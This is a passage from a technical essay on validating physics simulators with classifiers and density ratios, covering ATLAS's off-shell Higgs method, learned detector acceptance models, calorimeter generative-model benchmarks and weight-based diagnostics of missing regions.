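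Here S stands for the signal alone, B for the background alone, and SBI for both together with their interference. Each ν is an expected number of events. At μ = 1 only the SBI term is left, and at μ = 0 only the background term. Because of the square roots, the shape of the distribution changes with μ in a complicated way, and no single variable is best to plot for all values of μ.

ATLAS dropped the histogram and computed p(x|μ) for each event from classifier ratios, using 14 variables in the final measurement. On the same data, the expected significance of the off-shell signal rose from 0.5 to 1.3 standard deviations, and the observed significance from 0.8 to 2.5. The expected figures are a better guide to how well the method works, because the observed ones partly reflect chance.

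The drawback of ATLAS's new method is that classifier errors can bias the result. In an ordinary analysis, physicists use the classifier's output only as a variable to plot, and they take the expected contents of each bin from simulation. A badly trained classifier then makes the analysis less sensitive but doesn't bias it. The new method puts the ratio directly into the likelihood. The test statistic is the sum over all events of −2 times the logarithm of the ratio, and the usual 68% interval ends about where this sum has risen by 1 above its minimum. If the networks misjudge the ratio between two values of μ by 0.1% on average, always in the same direction, the error in the sum reaches 2 over 1,000 events, which is enough to push the correct value out of the interval.

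ATLAS divides the density of each process by the density of one common process, which it calls the reference process. The reference density corresponds to q, the surrogate, in the terms used so far. The choice of reference does not affect the result, because its density cancels when one compares two values of μ. But that density must be greater than zero wherever there are events to analyse. Where it is almost zero, every ratio becomes huge, and the result depends on large numbers cancelling precisely.

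The demonstration in the method paper used the signal process alone as the denominator. ATLAS used a mixture of two processes in its measurement, so that each could cover regions where the other is rare. It also excluded regions where the ratio was unreliable by a fixed rule, using a separate network to select events that resemble the signal and applying the ratios only to those. For the remaining events, it used jet counts.

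To get accurate ratios, ATLAS averages many networks, each with five hidden layers of 1,000 nodes. In the ATLAS method paper, each ensemble had 500 networks, each trained on a different random resampling of the events, and the final set took about 4,000 hours of graphics-processor time. The measurement used between 100 and 700 networks per ratio, with the most for processes that differed strongly from the denominator. It also split the events into ten parts so that no network evaluated an event it had been trained on. Otherwise the networks would have been overconfident about rare events.

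### The ATLAS checks and what each can miss

Averaging does not guarantee a correct ratio, so ATLAS checks the result in several ways. Others have adopted these checks. For example, *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* lists reweighting closure, calibration, ensemble stability and fits to independent simulation as its tests.

**Reweighting closure.** ATLAS ran this test on histograms of the combined mass of the four particles and of many other variables. Agreement in single variables is weak evidence that the variables vary together correctly, as the example of the two independent quantities showed, and plots become impractical beyond two dimensions. Histograms also test the weights poorly in the tails, where there are so few events that almost any weights would give agreement within the error bars.

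**Closure on quantities not used in training.** ATLAS also compared a variable that was not an input to the networks, computed from the theoretical formula for the signal process. It combines many of the inputs, so agreement is evidence that the networks have learned some of the correlations between them. But like the angle between the top quarks at CMS, it is a function of the inputs, so it cannot reveal a difference in something the inputs leave out. The CMS check of the jet count did reveal such a difference.

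Rogozhnikov's test can also be applied here, with a second classifier trained to separate the target sample from the reweighted one. This network can be larger than the original ones. If the weights are perfect, its AUC should be 0.5. In the measurement, the second network found no difference between the samples. The test covers all the variables jointly, so it goes beyond any set of histograms. However, ATLAS notes that it "probes a limited range of the complete phase space" and only confirms what the histograms already show.

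A small missing region barely changes the AUC, as Das and colleagues found with their jets. Losing 1% of events raises it to 0.505 at most. With 10,000 held-out events of each kind and no real difference, the AUC has a random error of about 0.004, so a simulator passes at the 5% level if its AUC is below about 0.507. Even a perfect classifier would therefore miss a 1% loss about two times in three.

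**Normalisation closure** requires the weights to average 1 over the surrogate, so that they add up to the right total. ATLAS uses this check to catch numerical problems where the classifier's output is very close to 0 or 1 and the odds become extreme. The condition is necessary but very weak. In the three-bin example, the overconfident classifier's weights averaged 1 after normalisation and still made the surrogate worse. Some methods rescale the weights to average 1, so they pass the check automatically.

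*Finite Asimov Sample Construction in Unbinned Neural Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) makes the same point by comparing 100,000 imaginary data sets generated from a weighted sample with 100,000 generated directly from the simulator, for a toy problem with five variables. The test statistic had nearly the same distribution in both. The paper attributes this agreement to well-trained ratios and warns that normalisation does not guarantee it, especially in sparsely populated tails.

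ATLAS plotted calibration curves for its ensembles. These curves would reveal the overconfident classifier, but not one that lacks useful information. The classifier given only whether an event is in the middle bin outputs 0.5 for every event, and half of those events do come from the reference, so it is perfectly calibrated. But its weights are all 1, so they correct nothing.

For the same reason, correcting the calibration afterwards doesn't necessarily correct the ratio. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) notes that one can recalibrate a classifier even when its ratio is a poor approximation, but *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) reports that recalibration typically fails in this kind of inference. ATLAS found that an added calibration step improved the calibration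 curves but could worsen the results of the other tests, and left it out.

**Ensemble spread.** If the networks in an ensemble disagree about an event, there were probably too few training events like it. ATLAS propagates this disagreement to the final result by repeating the fit with random subsets of the networks. This contributed an uncertainty of less than 0.01 on μ, compared with a total uncertainty of about −0.54 and +0.75. But all the networks have the same structure and inputs, and learn from overlapping samples of the same simulated events, so they can share errors that don't show up as disagreement and that averaging doesn't remove.

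ATLAS also tested the whole chain at once by running the fit on simulated data sets with known values of μ. Over a wide range of μ, the fit recovered the right value within the statistical error of the simulation. This is the most useful of the checks because it gives the error in the units of the final result, so one can compare it with the uncertainty of the measurement. It is a weaker test for individual events, since errors in different regions can cancel in the fit.

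The networks passed these tests partly because ATLAS had tuned them to do so. It chose their settings mainly for performance on the calibration and reweighting tests, and strictly required correct recovery of μ. This is a sensible way to build a good estimator, but it makes the test results weaker evidence. ATLAS also tried a data set with a new problem, which provides stronger evidence. It replaced the simulation of the largest background with one from a different generator, and the fit still recovered the correct μ.

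Comparing two generators also begins to test whether the simulation is right, which the other tests leave open. *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) stresses that calibration tests use only simulated events, so they can show that a network has learned its simulator badly but not that the simulator differs from nature. To address that possibility, ATLAS relies on real events with little signal and on 127 adjustable parameters that represent the known uncertainties in the detector and the theory.

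## A learned acceptance model for a particle detector

CMS and ATLAS apply classifiers to events that other programs have already simulated. *Machine Learned Particle Detector Simulations* (Darulis, Tyson and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a classifier within a fast simulator to estimate how likely the detector is to find each particle.

A detector's acceptance is the probability that it registers and reconstructs a particle with given properties. It is below 1 because some particles miss the detector and others pass through it without leaving a usable signal. Physicists have to correct for these losses when they measure how often a reaction occurs. They usually estimate the acceptance by running many generated particles through a simulation program such as Geant4 and dividing the number accepted by the number generated in each bin. Like histogram reweighting, this method leaves too few events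 per bin when the acceptance depends on several variables at once.

### Accept or reject, then distort

The simulator handles one particle at a time, with separate models for protons, positive pions and other particle types. An event generator supplies the particle's true momentum and direction, x, which the simulator processes in two stages.

1. Compute the acceptance A(x) and draw a random number between 0 and 1. Keep the particle if the number is below A(x), and discard it otherwise.
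2. Draw a random measurement error for each particle kept, and add it to the true momentum and direction.

The second stage uses decision trees instead of a classifier. Darulis and colleagues let the trees memorise a million simulated particles, so that each tree matches a new particle to a similar training particle and returns that particle's measurement error. A single tree would return the same error every time it received the same particle, so they gave each tree five random numbers as extra inputs, trained 50 trees with different random numbers, and picked one tree at random for each particle. With more random inputs, the errors varied more smoothly but matched the true spread less accurately. The whole simulator produces at least 10,000 particles per second.

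### When the odds equal the acceptance

In the first stage, the classifier separates accepted particles from generated ones, both taken from the same full simulation. The generated class contains every particle that went into the simulation, and the accepted class contains the particles that the detector found, described by their true momenta. An accepted particle therefore appears in both classes.

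Let g(x) be the density of generated particles and Ā the mean acceptance. The accepted particles then have the density

a(x) = A(x) g(x)/Ā,

where dividing by Ā makes the total equal to 1. Out of N generated particles, the detector accepts about ĀN. If the training set keeps these natural class sizes, the best classifier's odds are

C/(1 − C) = ĀN a(x) / (N g(x)) = A(x).

The odds therefore equal the acceptance without any correction. The density g(x) cancels, so physicists can train the model on evenly spread particles and use it for any reaction that stays within the same range. This requires x to be the particle's true properties. *Analysis-ready Generative Unfolding* (2025) describes a related acceptance correction based on measured quantities. Its ratio depends on which true particles produced each measurement, and the correction gets the distribution wrong near an edge.

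With equally many examples in each class, the odds are a(x)/g(x) = A(x)/Ā. This ratio averages exactly 1 over all generated particles, so unless the acceptance is the same everywhere, it exceeds 1 somewhere and can't serve as a probability there. In the toy detector that Darulis and colleagues used, the highest acceptance is 0.855 and the mean is about 0.6, so the odds reach about 1.43. An accept-or-reject step would keep every particle there, while the detector keeps 85.5%. Where the true acceptance is half the maximum, the odds would be 0.71, so the simulator would keep 71% of particles while the detector keeps about 43%. Both the total number of accepted particles and the shape of their distribution would be wrong.

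Multiplying the odds by Ā solves the problem. *Efficient many-jet event generation with Flow Matching* (2025) describes a different remedy that event generators use for weights above 1, which is to estimate the largest weight and divide every weight by it. That would restore the shape here, but it would still keep 100% of the best-detected particles, and the model also has to reproduce the fraction that the detector loses.

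Darulis and colleagues write their formula as a ratio of probability densities and use the result directly as a probability, which works only if the two classes keep their natural sizes. With those sizes, the usual correction for unequal classes would be a mistake, because it would turn an acceptance of 0.855 into 1.43. *Applications of Density Ratio Estimation in Experimental Hadron Spectroscopy* (Tyson and Glazier, 2025) makes the class sizes explicit by putting all accepted events in one class and all events in the other. The published code, *macparticles* by Tyson, Glazier and Darulis, lets users choose what fraction of each file to train on. Choosing different fractions for the two classes rescales every acceptance unless the user corrects for it.

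With natural class sizes, the best classifier's output never exceeds 0.5. Even for a particle with an acceptance of 0.855, the output is 0.855/1.855, or 0.46. The classifier would therefore label every particle "generated", so its accuracy is irrelevant and only the calibration of its probabilities matters.

A simpler choice is to train on accepted particles against rejected ones. The rejected particles have a density proportional to (1 − A(x)) g(x), so the best output is

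C = A g / (A g + (1 − A) g) = A(x).

A classifier trained on accepted against rejected particles outputs the acceptance itself, which always lies between 0 and 1. Training on accepted against generated particles requires converting the output into odds, which magnifies errors. At an output of 0.46, the conversion multiplies a small error by 1/(1 − 0.46)², or about 3.4, so an error of 0.01 in the output becomes 0.034 in the acceptance. But this method needs no list of rejected particles, and the *macparticles* code can work from two separate files, one of generated and one of reconstructed events. When the simulation does record which particles it lost, accepted against rejected seems the safer default.

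Di Bello, Shlomi and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency Parameterization with Neural Networks*, made the simpler choice for a related problem, estimating the probability that an algorithm recognises a jet as coming from a b quark. They also replaced the random accept-or-reject step with weights. If an analysis requires two such jets and each has a 1% chance of passing, random selection keeps about 100 of a million events. Weighting keeps all of them and counts each as 0.0001 of an event, so the distributions fluctuate much less. The advantage of accept-or-reject is that its output looks like ordinary simulated data and needs no special treatment later.

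### Learning the holes in a toy detector

Darulis and colleagues tested the method on a formula instead of a real detector:

A = 0.9 × Φ((p − 2)/0.5) × 0.95,

except in dead regions, where A is 0. Here p is the momentum in GeV, between 0 and 10, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from near 0 to near 1 around 2 GeV. The detector misses everything within 5 degrees of the beam axis. It also has two dead bands, each about 20 degrees wide, in the azimuthal angle, which runs around the beam. The bands are slanted: they shift by one degree for every five degrees of polar angle, the angle from the beam. A model has to learn how the two angles combine to get them right.

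The training set contained one million particles, 20% of which were set aside to monitor the fit. The test set contained another million. The simpler models failed in different ways.

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| 100 boosted trees, up to 10 levels deep | Single variables good, including the gaps at the beam axis; dead bands blurred |
| Network with one layer of 16 nodes | Azimuthal angle completely wrong |
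| Network with layers of 512, 256, 128 and 16 nodes | Mostly good; edges near the beam axis and a dip in azimuth missed |
| Large network with quantile transform | Dead bands and gaps right; small errors in azimuth |
| Large network with quantile transform and a second classifier | Small further improvement |

Darulis and colleagues found that the boosted trees blurred the bands at every setting they tried. They point out that many classifiers avoid predicting a probability of exactly 0, so the model accepts a few particles where the real detector would find none. The gaps near the beam are difficult because only about 3,800 of every million generated particles point into them, and these particles contribute little to the training loss.

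Before training, the quantile transform replaces each input value with its rank among all the values, and then with the number at the same rank in a bell curve. This stretches the ends of each variable's range, where the gaps are. It also merged the two blocks of accepted particles on either side of the empty band into one rounded shape, which is probably easier for a network to learn.

For the last step, Darulis and colleagues trained boosted trees to correct the network. In *Converting sWeights to Probabilities with Density Ratios*, Glazier and Tyson (2024) explain how such a correction works. Suppose the network estimates the true acceptance A(x) as w(x). The second classifier compares the accepted particles with generated particles weighted by w(x), so its ideal odds are A(x)/w(x). Multiplying the network's estimate by this correction gives w × A/w = A. The correction is 1 wherever the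 network is already right, but no factor can correct an estimate that is wrongly 0.

This second classifier is similar to the one Rogozhnikov used to test reweighted events. But once its correction is part of the model, testing that model requires a third classifier and fresh data. The correction greatly improved the 16-node network but changed the large network only slightly.

Corrections of this kind reduce a bias towards smooth results but do not remove it. Glazier and Tyson measured the bias in a related task, separating a signal from nine times as much background. The signal had a wave pattern of amplitude 0.8, and two classifiers in sequence gave an average amplitude of 0.792 over 2,000 repetitions. The shortfall grew when the wave had more and narrower peaks. A chain of up to 25 classifiers restored the amplitude for the narrowest peaks, but the results then varied more from one training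 to the next. An acceptance model would probably have the same trouble at sharp edges, such as those of a dead band.

### Five million two-pion events

The final test used a complete reaction, in which a photon hits a proton and produces two pions:

γ + p → p + π⁺ + π⁻.

Darulis and colleagues generated five million events with a photon energy of 10 GeV and trained a separate model for each of the three outgoing particles. They sent the same events through the learned simulator and the toy formulas. The two agreed well in each particle's momentum and direction, in the combined masses, and in the production and decay angles. The errors on the polar angle were slightly too broad. The average ratio of toy to learned events was just over 0.99, so the learned simulator's overall normalisation was correct to about 1%.

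The remaining 1% is probably a real bias. If the detector accepted all three particles in even a tenth of the events, each sample would contain 500,000 such events, and the ratio would have a random error of only about 0.2%. A test of "no difference" would then reject the simulator, while an equivalence test with a tolerance of 2% would pass it on this one quantity.

A correct total can also hide errors in particular regions. Suppose a model gave an acceptance of 5% inside the dead bands, which contain about 11% of the generated particles. That would add 0.0056 to a mean acceptance of 0.6, an error of less than 1%, but all the extra particles would be where the detector detects nothing. Maps of the two angles would show this error, and Darulis and colleagues did look at such maps, but most of their evidence consists of plots of one or two variables, judged by eye. A toy formula would have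 allowed a stricter check, because it gives the true acceptance of every particle.

The toy also makes the task easier than a real detector would. Its acceptance is a product of a few simple factors in three variables, and the test events fill the available momenta evenly. *Toward a generative modeling analysis of CLAS exclusive 2π photoproduction* (Alghamdi, Alanazi and colleagues, 2023) describes a closure test closer to real conditions. The test used a realistic model of the same reaction, in which several mechanisms overlap, and included the effects of CLAS, an earlier detector at Jefferson Lab, the US electron accelerator laboratory in Virginia. Its success does not show that the acceptance model would work, because the generative networks performed the reverse task of removing detector effects.

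Training is partly random, and Darulis and colleagues often got inaccurate models, so they advise training several times and keeping the model with the best agreement. Di Bello and colleagues instead averaged 20 networks, as ATLAS does with its much larger ensembles. Choosing a model by its agreement makes that agreement weaker evidence that the model is accurate. If each training missed the normalisation by a random amount of around 2%, the best of ten would typically miss it by only 0.2%, but would be no better than the others at anything unrelated to the normalisation. The chosen model therefore needs to be tested again, on quantities and data that weren't used to choose it.

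The simulator also accepts or rejects each particle separately, so the chance of finding all three is the product of their acceptances. In a real detector, these acceptances can be correlated. Two particles that fly close together can leave overlapping tracks, and the trigger, which selects the events to record, responds to the event as a whole. Darulis and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out such correlations. The toy detector leaves them out too, so the two-pion test could not have shown how much they matter.

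### Comparing the model with full simulation

The learned acceptance model is the surrogate here, and the full simulation is the reference. The classifier inside the model is not a comparison of the two. Its AUC depends on how unevenly the detector accepts particles. A detector that found exactly half of all particles, regardless of momentum and direction, would give an AUC of 0.5, and so would a perfect detector. The AUC therefore contains no information about whether the model is accurate. Certifying the model requires running new particles through both it and the full simulation, and comparing the results with a tolerance fixed in advance.

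Checking a single number this way is practical. With 100,000 new particles and a mean acceptance of 0.6, the full simulation gives a 90% interval of about ±0.25 percentage points. If the learned model's mean acceptance differs from the simulated mean by less than about 0.75 points, that interval is narrow enough to show that the model's mean is right to within one point. At one particle per second, the full simulation would take 28 hours on one processor. If an analysis depends on the acceptance in 100 separate regions, each region gets only 1,000 particles and its interval widens to ±2.5 points.

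Jefferson Lab has since provided a more realistic reference. Tyson and Glazier trained the method on the full Geant4 simulation of CLAS12, the successor to CLAS. The full simulation produces about one event per second, and the learned one about 10,000. Glazier, in *Machine Learned Simulations*, puts the time for eight million events at 10 minutes instead of 100 days. Tyson and Glazier also address the correlations between particles, with a further learned factor that takes all of them as input:

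A(p₁, p₂, p₃) ≈ A(p₁) A(p₂) A(p₃) × K(p₁, p₂, p₃).

They tried this on a reaction that produces a neutron, two kaons and a pion along with the scattered electron. Both presentations show the agreement in plots without giving a tolerance, so they support the uses Glazier recommends, planning studies and simulating backgrounds, more than precise measurement. Darulis and colleagues likewise expect measurements that need accurate normalisation to use the most realistic simulation available.

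Tyson and Glazier also want to learn the acceptance for neutrons from real data. When an electron hits a proton and produces a pion and a neutron, physicists can work out where the neutron went from the electron and the pion. They can then check how often the detector found it. A model trained on these data would not inherit errors from a simulation.

*The LHCb ultra-fast simulation option, Lamarr* (Anderlini, Barbetti and colleagues, 2023) describes LHCb's fastest simulator, which also works in two stages. Boosted trees and neural networks decide which charged particles the detector finds, and generative networks add the measurement errors. In a test on decays of a particle containing a b quark, Lamarr agreed well with Geant4 for charged particles and cut the processor time for simulation by a factor of about 100. *Machine learning in LHCb Simulation* (Mazurek, 2025) reports that comparisons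 with standard simulation also showed that Lamarr does not reproduce mistakes in the reconstruction of neutral particles. Two photons can merge into a single energy deposit, and one electron can radiate photons that leave several. A model that turns each true particle into at most one measured particle cannot produce either effect.

*GPT-Based Fast Simulation of CLAS12 Detector Hits via Conditional Autoregressive Generation* (Granger, Giroux and colleagues, 2026) presents a generative model of the CLAS12 calorimeter and compares it with Geant4 events from a test set. The mean shower position differed by 0.12 detector strips. Two independent Geant4 samples differed by 0.15 strips, so the comparison found no error in the mean position but could not have detected one much smaller than 0.15 strips.

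### Using the model as a filter

Darulis and colleagues also suggest a use that doesn't require an accurate acceptance model. Many simulations spend most of their time on events that the detector will miss. A simulation could use the learned model to select at random which events to simulate fully, then weight those events to correct their distributions.

Suppose an event x goes through full simulation with probability k(x), and each event that does is given a weight of 1/k(x). Since k × 1/k = 1, every kind of event contributes as much on average as it would have without the filter. If k is a poor estimate of the true acceptance, the result is noisier but still unbiased, as long as k is never 0 for an event that the detector might accept.

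Setting k equal to the acceptance is the obvious choice, but it saves less than it appears to. For example, a sample of a million particles might include 100,000 with an acceptance of 0.9 and 900,000 with an acceptance of 0.01.

| Chance of full simulation | Particles fully simulated | Effective size of accepted sample | Effective size per 1,000 simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for all | 1,000,000 | 99,000 | 99 |
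| A (0.9 or 0.01) | 99,000 | 9,800 | 99 |
| √A (0.95 or 0.1) | 185,000 | 53,000 | 287 |

With k = A, the filter cuts both the number of full simulations and the effective sample size by a factor of ten, because the few accepted particles from the poorly detected group count 100 times each and dominate the statistical error. The same cancellation happens for any mix of acceptances above zero, so the only real saving comes from skipping particles that the detector never finds. Making k proportional to the square root of the acceptance gives the largest effective sample size for a given effort, if every full simulation takes the same effort and generating particles takes none. In the example, this gives almost three times as much precision for the same effort.

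Researchers at Belle II, an experiment at an electron-positron collider in Japan, have tested a filter of this kind on simulated data. Only about 6% of the simulated events pass the later analysis selection. In *Improved selective background Monte Carlo simulation at Belle II*, Yu, Hartmann and colleagues (2023) trained a network to set sampling probabilities that minimise the time needed to reach a given effective sample size. When they weighted each kept event by the inverse of its sampling probability, the filter was 2.1 times as fast as simulating every event in full, and they found almost no bias in 14 physics variables.

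They also tried a fixed threshold, which discards every event that scores below it, and trained boosted trees to reweight the remaining events. This method was 5.5 to 6.5 times as fast, but the worst-affected variable was off by about 8 to 15 standard deviations. Events below the threshold are never simulated, so the weights can only make similar events above it count for more, and these are not similar enough in every variable.

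## Classifier tests of learned calorimeter simulators

The learned simulator of Darulis and colleagues reduces the detector's response to a yes-or-no decision and a few measurement errors. A calorimeter's response to one particle is more like a three-dimensional image, with hundreds or thousands of energies that depend on one another. Physicists now train generative models to produce these images and often test the results with a classifier.

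### Showers and the models that imitate them

When a high-energy photon enters a calorimeter, it soon turns into an electron and a positron. These radiate more photons, which turn into more pairs, and this shower of particles grows until they have too little energy to produce more. Pions also collide with atomic nuclei, so their showers vary more. The simulator outputs the energy deposited in each cell of a grid of small volumes, or voxels. Many voxels are empty, and the energies in the others span several orders of magnitude.

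A generative model is a neural network that produces these energies directly, instead of following every particle as Geant4 does. It learns from Geant4 showers how to turn random numbers into new showers for a given incoming energy. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is trained to produce showers that a second network, a classifier, cannot distinguish from the Geant4 ones. Variational autoencoders (VAEs) learn to compress showers into a code and expand it again. Normalising flows reshape random numbers through reversible steps, and diffusion models start from noise and remove it gradually.

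A proper test of a GAN's showers needs a new classifier, trained as well as possible after the generator is finished. The classifier inside the GAN can't serve as the final test because, as Das and colleagues point out, GAN training keeps it well short of its best performance so that the two networks can reach a balance.

### From CaloFlow to the CaloChallenge

*CaloFlow* (2021) used a normalising flow to generate calorimeter showers, and compared them with showers from Geant4 and from an earlier GAN. It compared average images and histograms, then trained classifiers to separate generated showers from Geant4 ones. *CaloFlow II* (Krause and Shih, 2021) trained a faster "student" network to imitate the first network, the "teacher". The student is 500 times as fast as the teacher and 10,000 times as fast as Geant4. *CaloFlow II* used the classifier test again to check that the student's showers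 were still accurate.

*CaloChallenge 2022* (Krause, Faucci Giannelli and colleagues, 2024) applied the test on a much larger scale. In this community challenge, 23 research groups trained generative models on the same Geant4 data. They entered 31 models, many for more than one dataset, for a total of 59 submissions.

For each submission, the organisers trained ten classifiers from different random starting points and averaged their AUCs. For photons, each classifier was trained on 80,000 generated and 80,000 Geant4 showers, and the final evaluation used another 21,000 of each. One version of the classifier test used the voxel energies, called low-level features, and the other used high-level features, which are computed from the voxels and include the energy in each layer and the width of the shower.

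The table shows the low-level AUCs, where lower is better. The CaloFlow entries for the two electron datasets come from a later version of the model.

| Dataset | Voxels | Two Geant4 samples | CaloFlow teacher | CaloFlow student | Best submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photons | 368 | 0.499 | 0.733 | 0.761 | 0.626 (CaloINN) |
| Pions | 533 | 0.609 | 0.845 | 0.884 | 0.676 (DNNCaloSim) |
| Electrons, coarse grid | 6,480 | 0.500 | 0.763 | 0.819 | 0.531 (CaloDREAM) |
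| Electrons, fine grid | 40,500 | 0.498 | 0.911 | 0.891 | 0.561 (CaloDiffusion) |

No submission matched Geant4 by this test. The student was usually a little easier to detect than the teacher, but it took 0.8 milliseconds per photon shower on a graphics card instead of 46. Across the challenge, diffusion models and their close relatives were generally the most accurate, and GANs and VAEs were generally the fastest. Normalising flows often gave the best compromise between accuracy and speed.

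The classifier could also separate two Geant4 samples of pions, with an AUC of 0.609. By the ceiling formula for the AUC, the total variation distance (TV) between them is at least 0.116. Krause and colleagues explain that the samples came from slightly different versions of the ATLAS software, and that they considered the differences too small to matter for physics. The AUC alone therefore cannot show whether a difference matters, and a rule that rejected every simulator with an AUC above 0.55 would have rejected Geant4.

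### How the rankings agreed and disagreed

Besides the AUCs, Krause and colleagues compared histograms of single quantities and computed two distances between samples. The Fréchet distance fits a multidimensional bell curve to the high-level features of each sample and measures how far apart the two curves are. The kernel distance is a version of the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of many functions over each sample. They also trained a classifier to distinguish the submissions from one another, then applied it to Geant4 showers to see which submission the showers resembled most.

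These measures mostly agreed on which submissions were good and which were poor. Submissions with low AUCs also tended to have accurate histograms and to score well with the many-way classifier, though there were exceptions.

DNNCaloSim, a VAE, had the best low-level AUC for pions, 0.676, and also ranked first with the many-way classifier. CaloDiffusion, a diffusion model, nearly matched its AUC at 0.680. But on high-level features, DNNCaloSim's AUC was 0.819 and CaloDiffusion's was 0.652. The Fréchet distance, multiplied by 1,000, was 465 for DNNCaloSim and 2.8 for CaloDiffusion, which placed DNNCaloSim third from last among 12 submissions.

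High-level features are computed from the voxels, so they contain no extra information, and a perfect classifier's low-level AUC would be at least as high as its high-level AUC. DNNCaloSim's low-level AUC was lower than its high-level AUC because the classifier had not learned the best way to combine the voxels. Krause and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the many submissions with this pattern, and recommend testing both kinds of features.

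A stronger classifier changed the results even more. For the electron datasets, the organisers also used a network designed to recognise spatial patterns. SuperCalo, a normalising flow, fell from fourth place to ninth out of 17 as its AUC rose from 0.694 to 0.986. The first AUC implies a TV of at least 0.22, and the second at least 0.83. The showers were the same in both tests, so the weaker network had missed most of the difference.

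The stronger network was less useful for ranking the submissions. On the fine electron grid, it gave 12 of the 15 an AUC of 0.994 or more, so Krause and colleagues used the weaker type of network to plot accuracy against speed. This is reasonable for choosing between imperfect models, but a test chosen because it spreads out the submissions' scores cannot certify that any of them is accurate.

For photons, the kernel distance failed to detect a difference between the diffusion model CaloScore and Geant4. The distance was consistent with zero, but a classifier using the same kind of high-level features separated the two with an AUC of 0.552 and a spread of only 0.005 between trainings.

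Later papers still use the challenge's test. *Fast, accurate, and precise detector simulation with vision transformers* (2025) follows its classifier settings closely, and *Lantern* (2026) runs the official evaluation program unmodified. But the classifier in *Lantern* has two hidden layers of 512 nodes, and the one in the challenge's published comparison had two of 2,048. AUCs from different classifiers are not directly comparable, as SuperCalo's two results show.

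### Three ways to distort a jet

Das and colleagues object to judging a generator by the AUC at all, or by any other single number. Their first example uses simulated jets and an artificial "generator" whose faults are known exactly. They changed the distribution of one quantity, the jet mass, by reweighting real simulated jets so that everything else about them stayed the same. They made three such changes:

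1. The tail cut removed all jets with a mass above 0.17, in the rescaled units of the dataset.
2. The smear multiplied the masses by random factors with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25.
3. The shift used random factors with a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

For each distortion, they trained a classifier on 100,000 distorted jets and 100,000 undistorted ones. They combined the outputs of 25 saved classifiers, then repeated the whole procedure to check that the result was stable.

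For the shift, as for the tail cut, the AUC stayed close to 0.5. The weights were more informative.

| Distortion | Distribution of the weights | Jets in the tails |
|---|---|---|
| Tail cut | Sharp peak near 1, and a long tail of large weights in the reference only | The missing heavy jets |
| Smear | Peak above 1, and a long tail of small weights | Surplus jets at both ends of the mass range |
| Shift | Small, symmetric tails on both sides | Surplus at one end of the mass range, shortage at the other |

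In each case, Das and colleagues found the fault by selecting the jets with extreme weights and plotting their masses. They call the distortions highly unrealistic, and real generators don't have such clear-cut faults. But the distortions are a good test of a metric, because a useful metric should detect a deliberate fault.

Das and colleagues took the example from Kansal and colleagues (2023), who found that the AUC was not very sensitive to this kind of distortion and that Fréchet and kernel distances detected it better. Das and colleagues reply that the problem was the AUC rather than the classifier, which had the necessary information. The AUC discarded that information, they argue, by averaging over all the jets.

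The two findings are compatible because one is about the AUC and the other is about the weights. However, the reply relies on plots of the weights, which don't give a false-alarm rate. The plots show that the weights can locate these faults, but not that a formal test based on the weights would perform better than the other distances.

### A missing region

If the surrogate never produces outcomes from a region that holds a fraction ε = 0.1% of the reference, but is otherwise correct, the best possible AUC is 0.5 + ε/2 = 0.5005. With 50,000 held-out examples of each kind, the AUC of an ordinary classifier has a random error of about 0.0018, more than three times the excess of 0.0005, because the classifier gives slightly different scores to examples that it should treat alike. At the 5% level, a test based on the AUC would need about seven million examples of each kind to detect the missing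 region 95% of the time.

Yet the same 50,000 examples contain clear evidence of the gap. About 50 reference examples fall in the missing region, and no surrogate examples do. If both sources were equally likely to produce such examples, the chance that all 50 came from the reference would be about one in 10¹⁵. If a classifier had learned to give this region large weights, the gap would be obvious in the tail. But the classifier would have to learn this from only about 100 of 100,000 training examples.

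Suppose physicists expect a new heavy particle to appear in the region the surrogate misses. Out of a million recorded events, about 1,000 from ordinary processes fall in that region, but the surrogate predicts none. The physicists could mistake all 1,000 for evidence of the new particle.

The same arithmetic applies to an AI evaluation, although this is an inference from the physics. If a model fails only in one kind of conversation, which makes up 0.1% of real traffic and never occurs in the simulated traffic, the evaluation will measure a failure rate of zero. The true rate could be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million conversations.

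### Reading the weights on both samples

Someone who computed weights only for the surrogate would see nothing wrong in this example, because the infinite weights all belong to reference events. Every surrogate event would have a weight of 1 − ε = 0.999, and the effective sample size would equal the actual one. The only clue would be that the weights average 0.999 instead of 1, and even a small error in the classifier would hide it.

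This follows from the definition of the weight. If the two samples are equally large and the classifier is well calibrated, then among events with weight w,

number of reference events = w × number of surrogate events.

Among events with a weight of 20, there are 20 reference events for each surrogate event. Large weights therefore show what the surrogate leaves out, and they are easiest to find in the reference sample. Among events with a weight of 0.05, there are 20 surrogate events for each reference event, so events that the surrogate produces too often are easiest to find in the surrogate sample. The reference never produces events with a weight of 0.

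Missing events are a more serious error than surplus events because reweighting cannot supply them. Reweighting can remove surplus events, with some loss of precision, and Das and colleagues consider impossible events tolerable if the generator can enforce the right boundaries.

Das and colleagues also examined a normalising flow that generates calorimeter showers. For positrons, its AUC was only 0.536. For photons, they selected the showers with weights above 1.6 or below 0.6 and found three groups:

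1. Showers with a few weak voxels in the first two layers and nothing in the third. The generator made too few of these.
2. Showers that looked the same in the first two layers but had a single active voxel in the third. The generator made too many.
3. Showers that left little energy in the first layer and developed late. The generator made too few.

The first two groups probably have the same cause. The training procedure adds a little noise to the voxels, and in these faint showers the noise can push a voxel above or below the detection threshold. Changing the noise might therefore fix both groups. The third group reflects real physics, because a photon can travel some distance before it turns into an electron and a positron.

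The last example is a generator of complete collision events that contain a Z boson and up to three jets. An early version made the peak in the Z boson's mass too wide. The classifier corrected this with weights of about 1.5 at the peak and 0.6 to 0.8 on either side. In an improved version, the extreme weights revealed a fault in the mass of the third jet. Physicists don't usually check this quantity for this kind of generator, so a list of histograms chosen in advance would have missed the fault.

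They also tried a generator that estimates its own uncertainty. It failed to learn that jets often appear close together, and its error bars did not cover the mistake. The classifier found the mistake because it compared the generated events with a reference.

### How precise the classifier has to be

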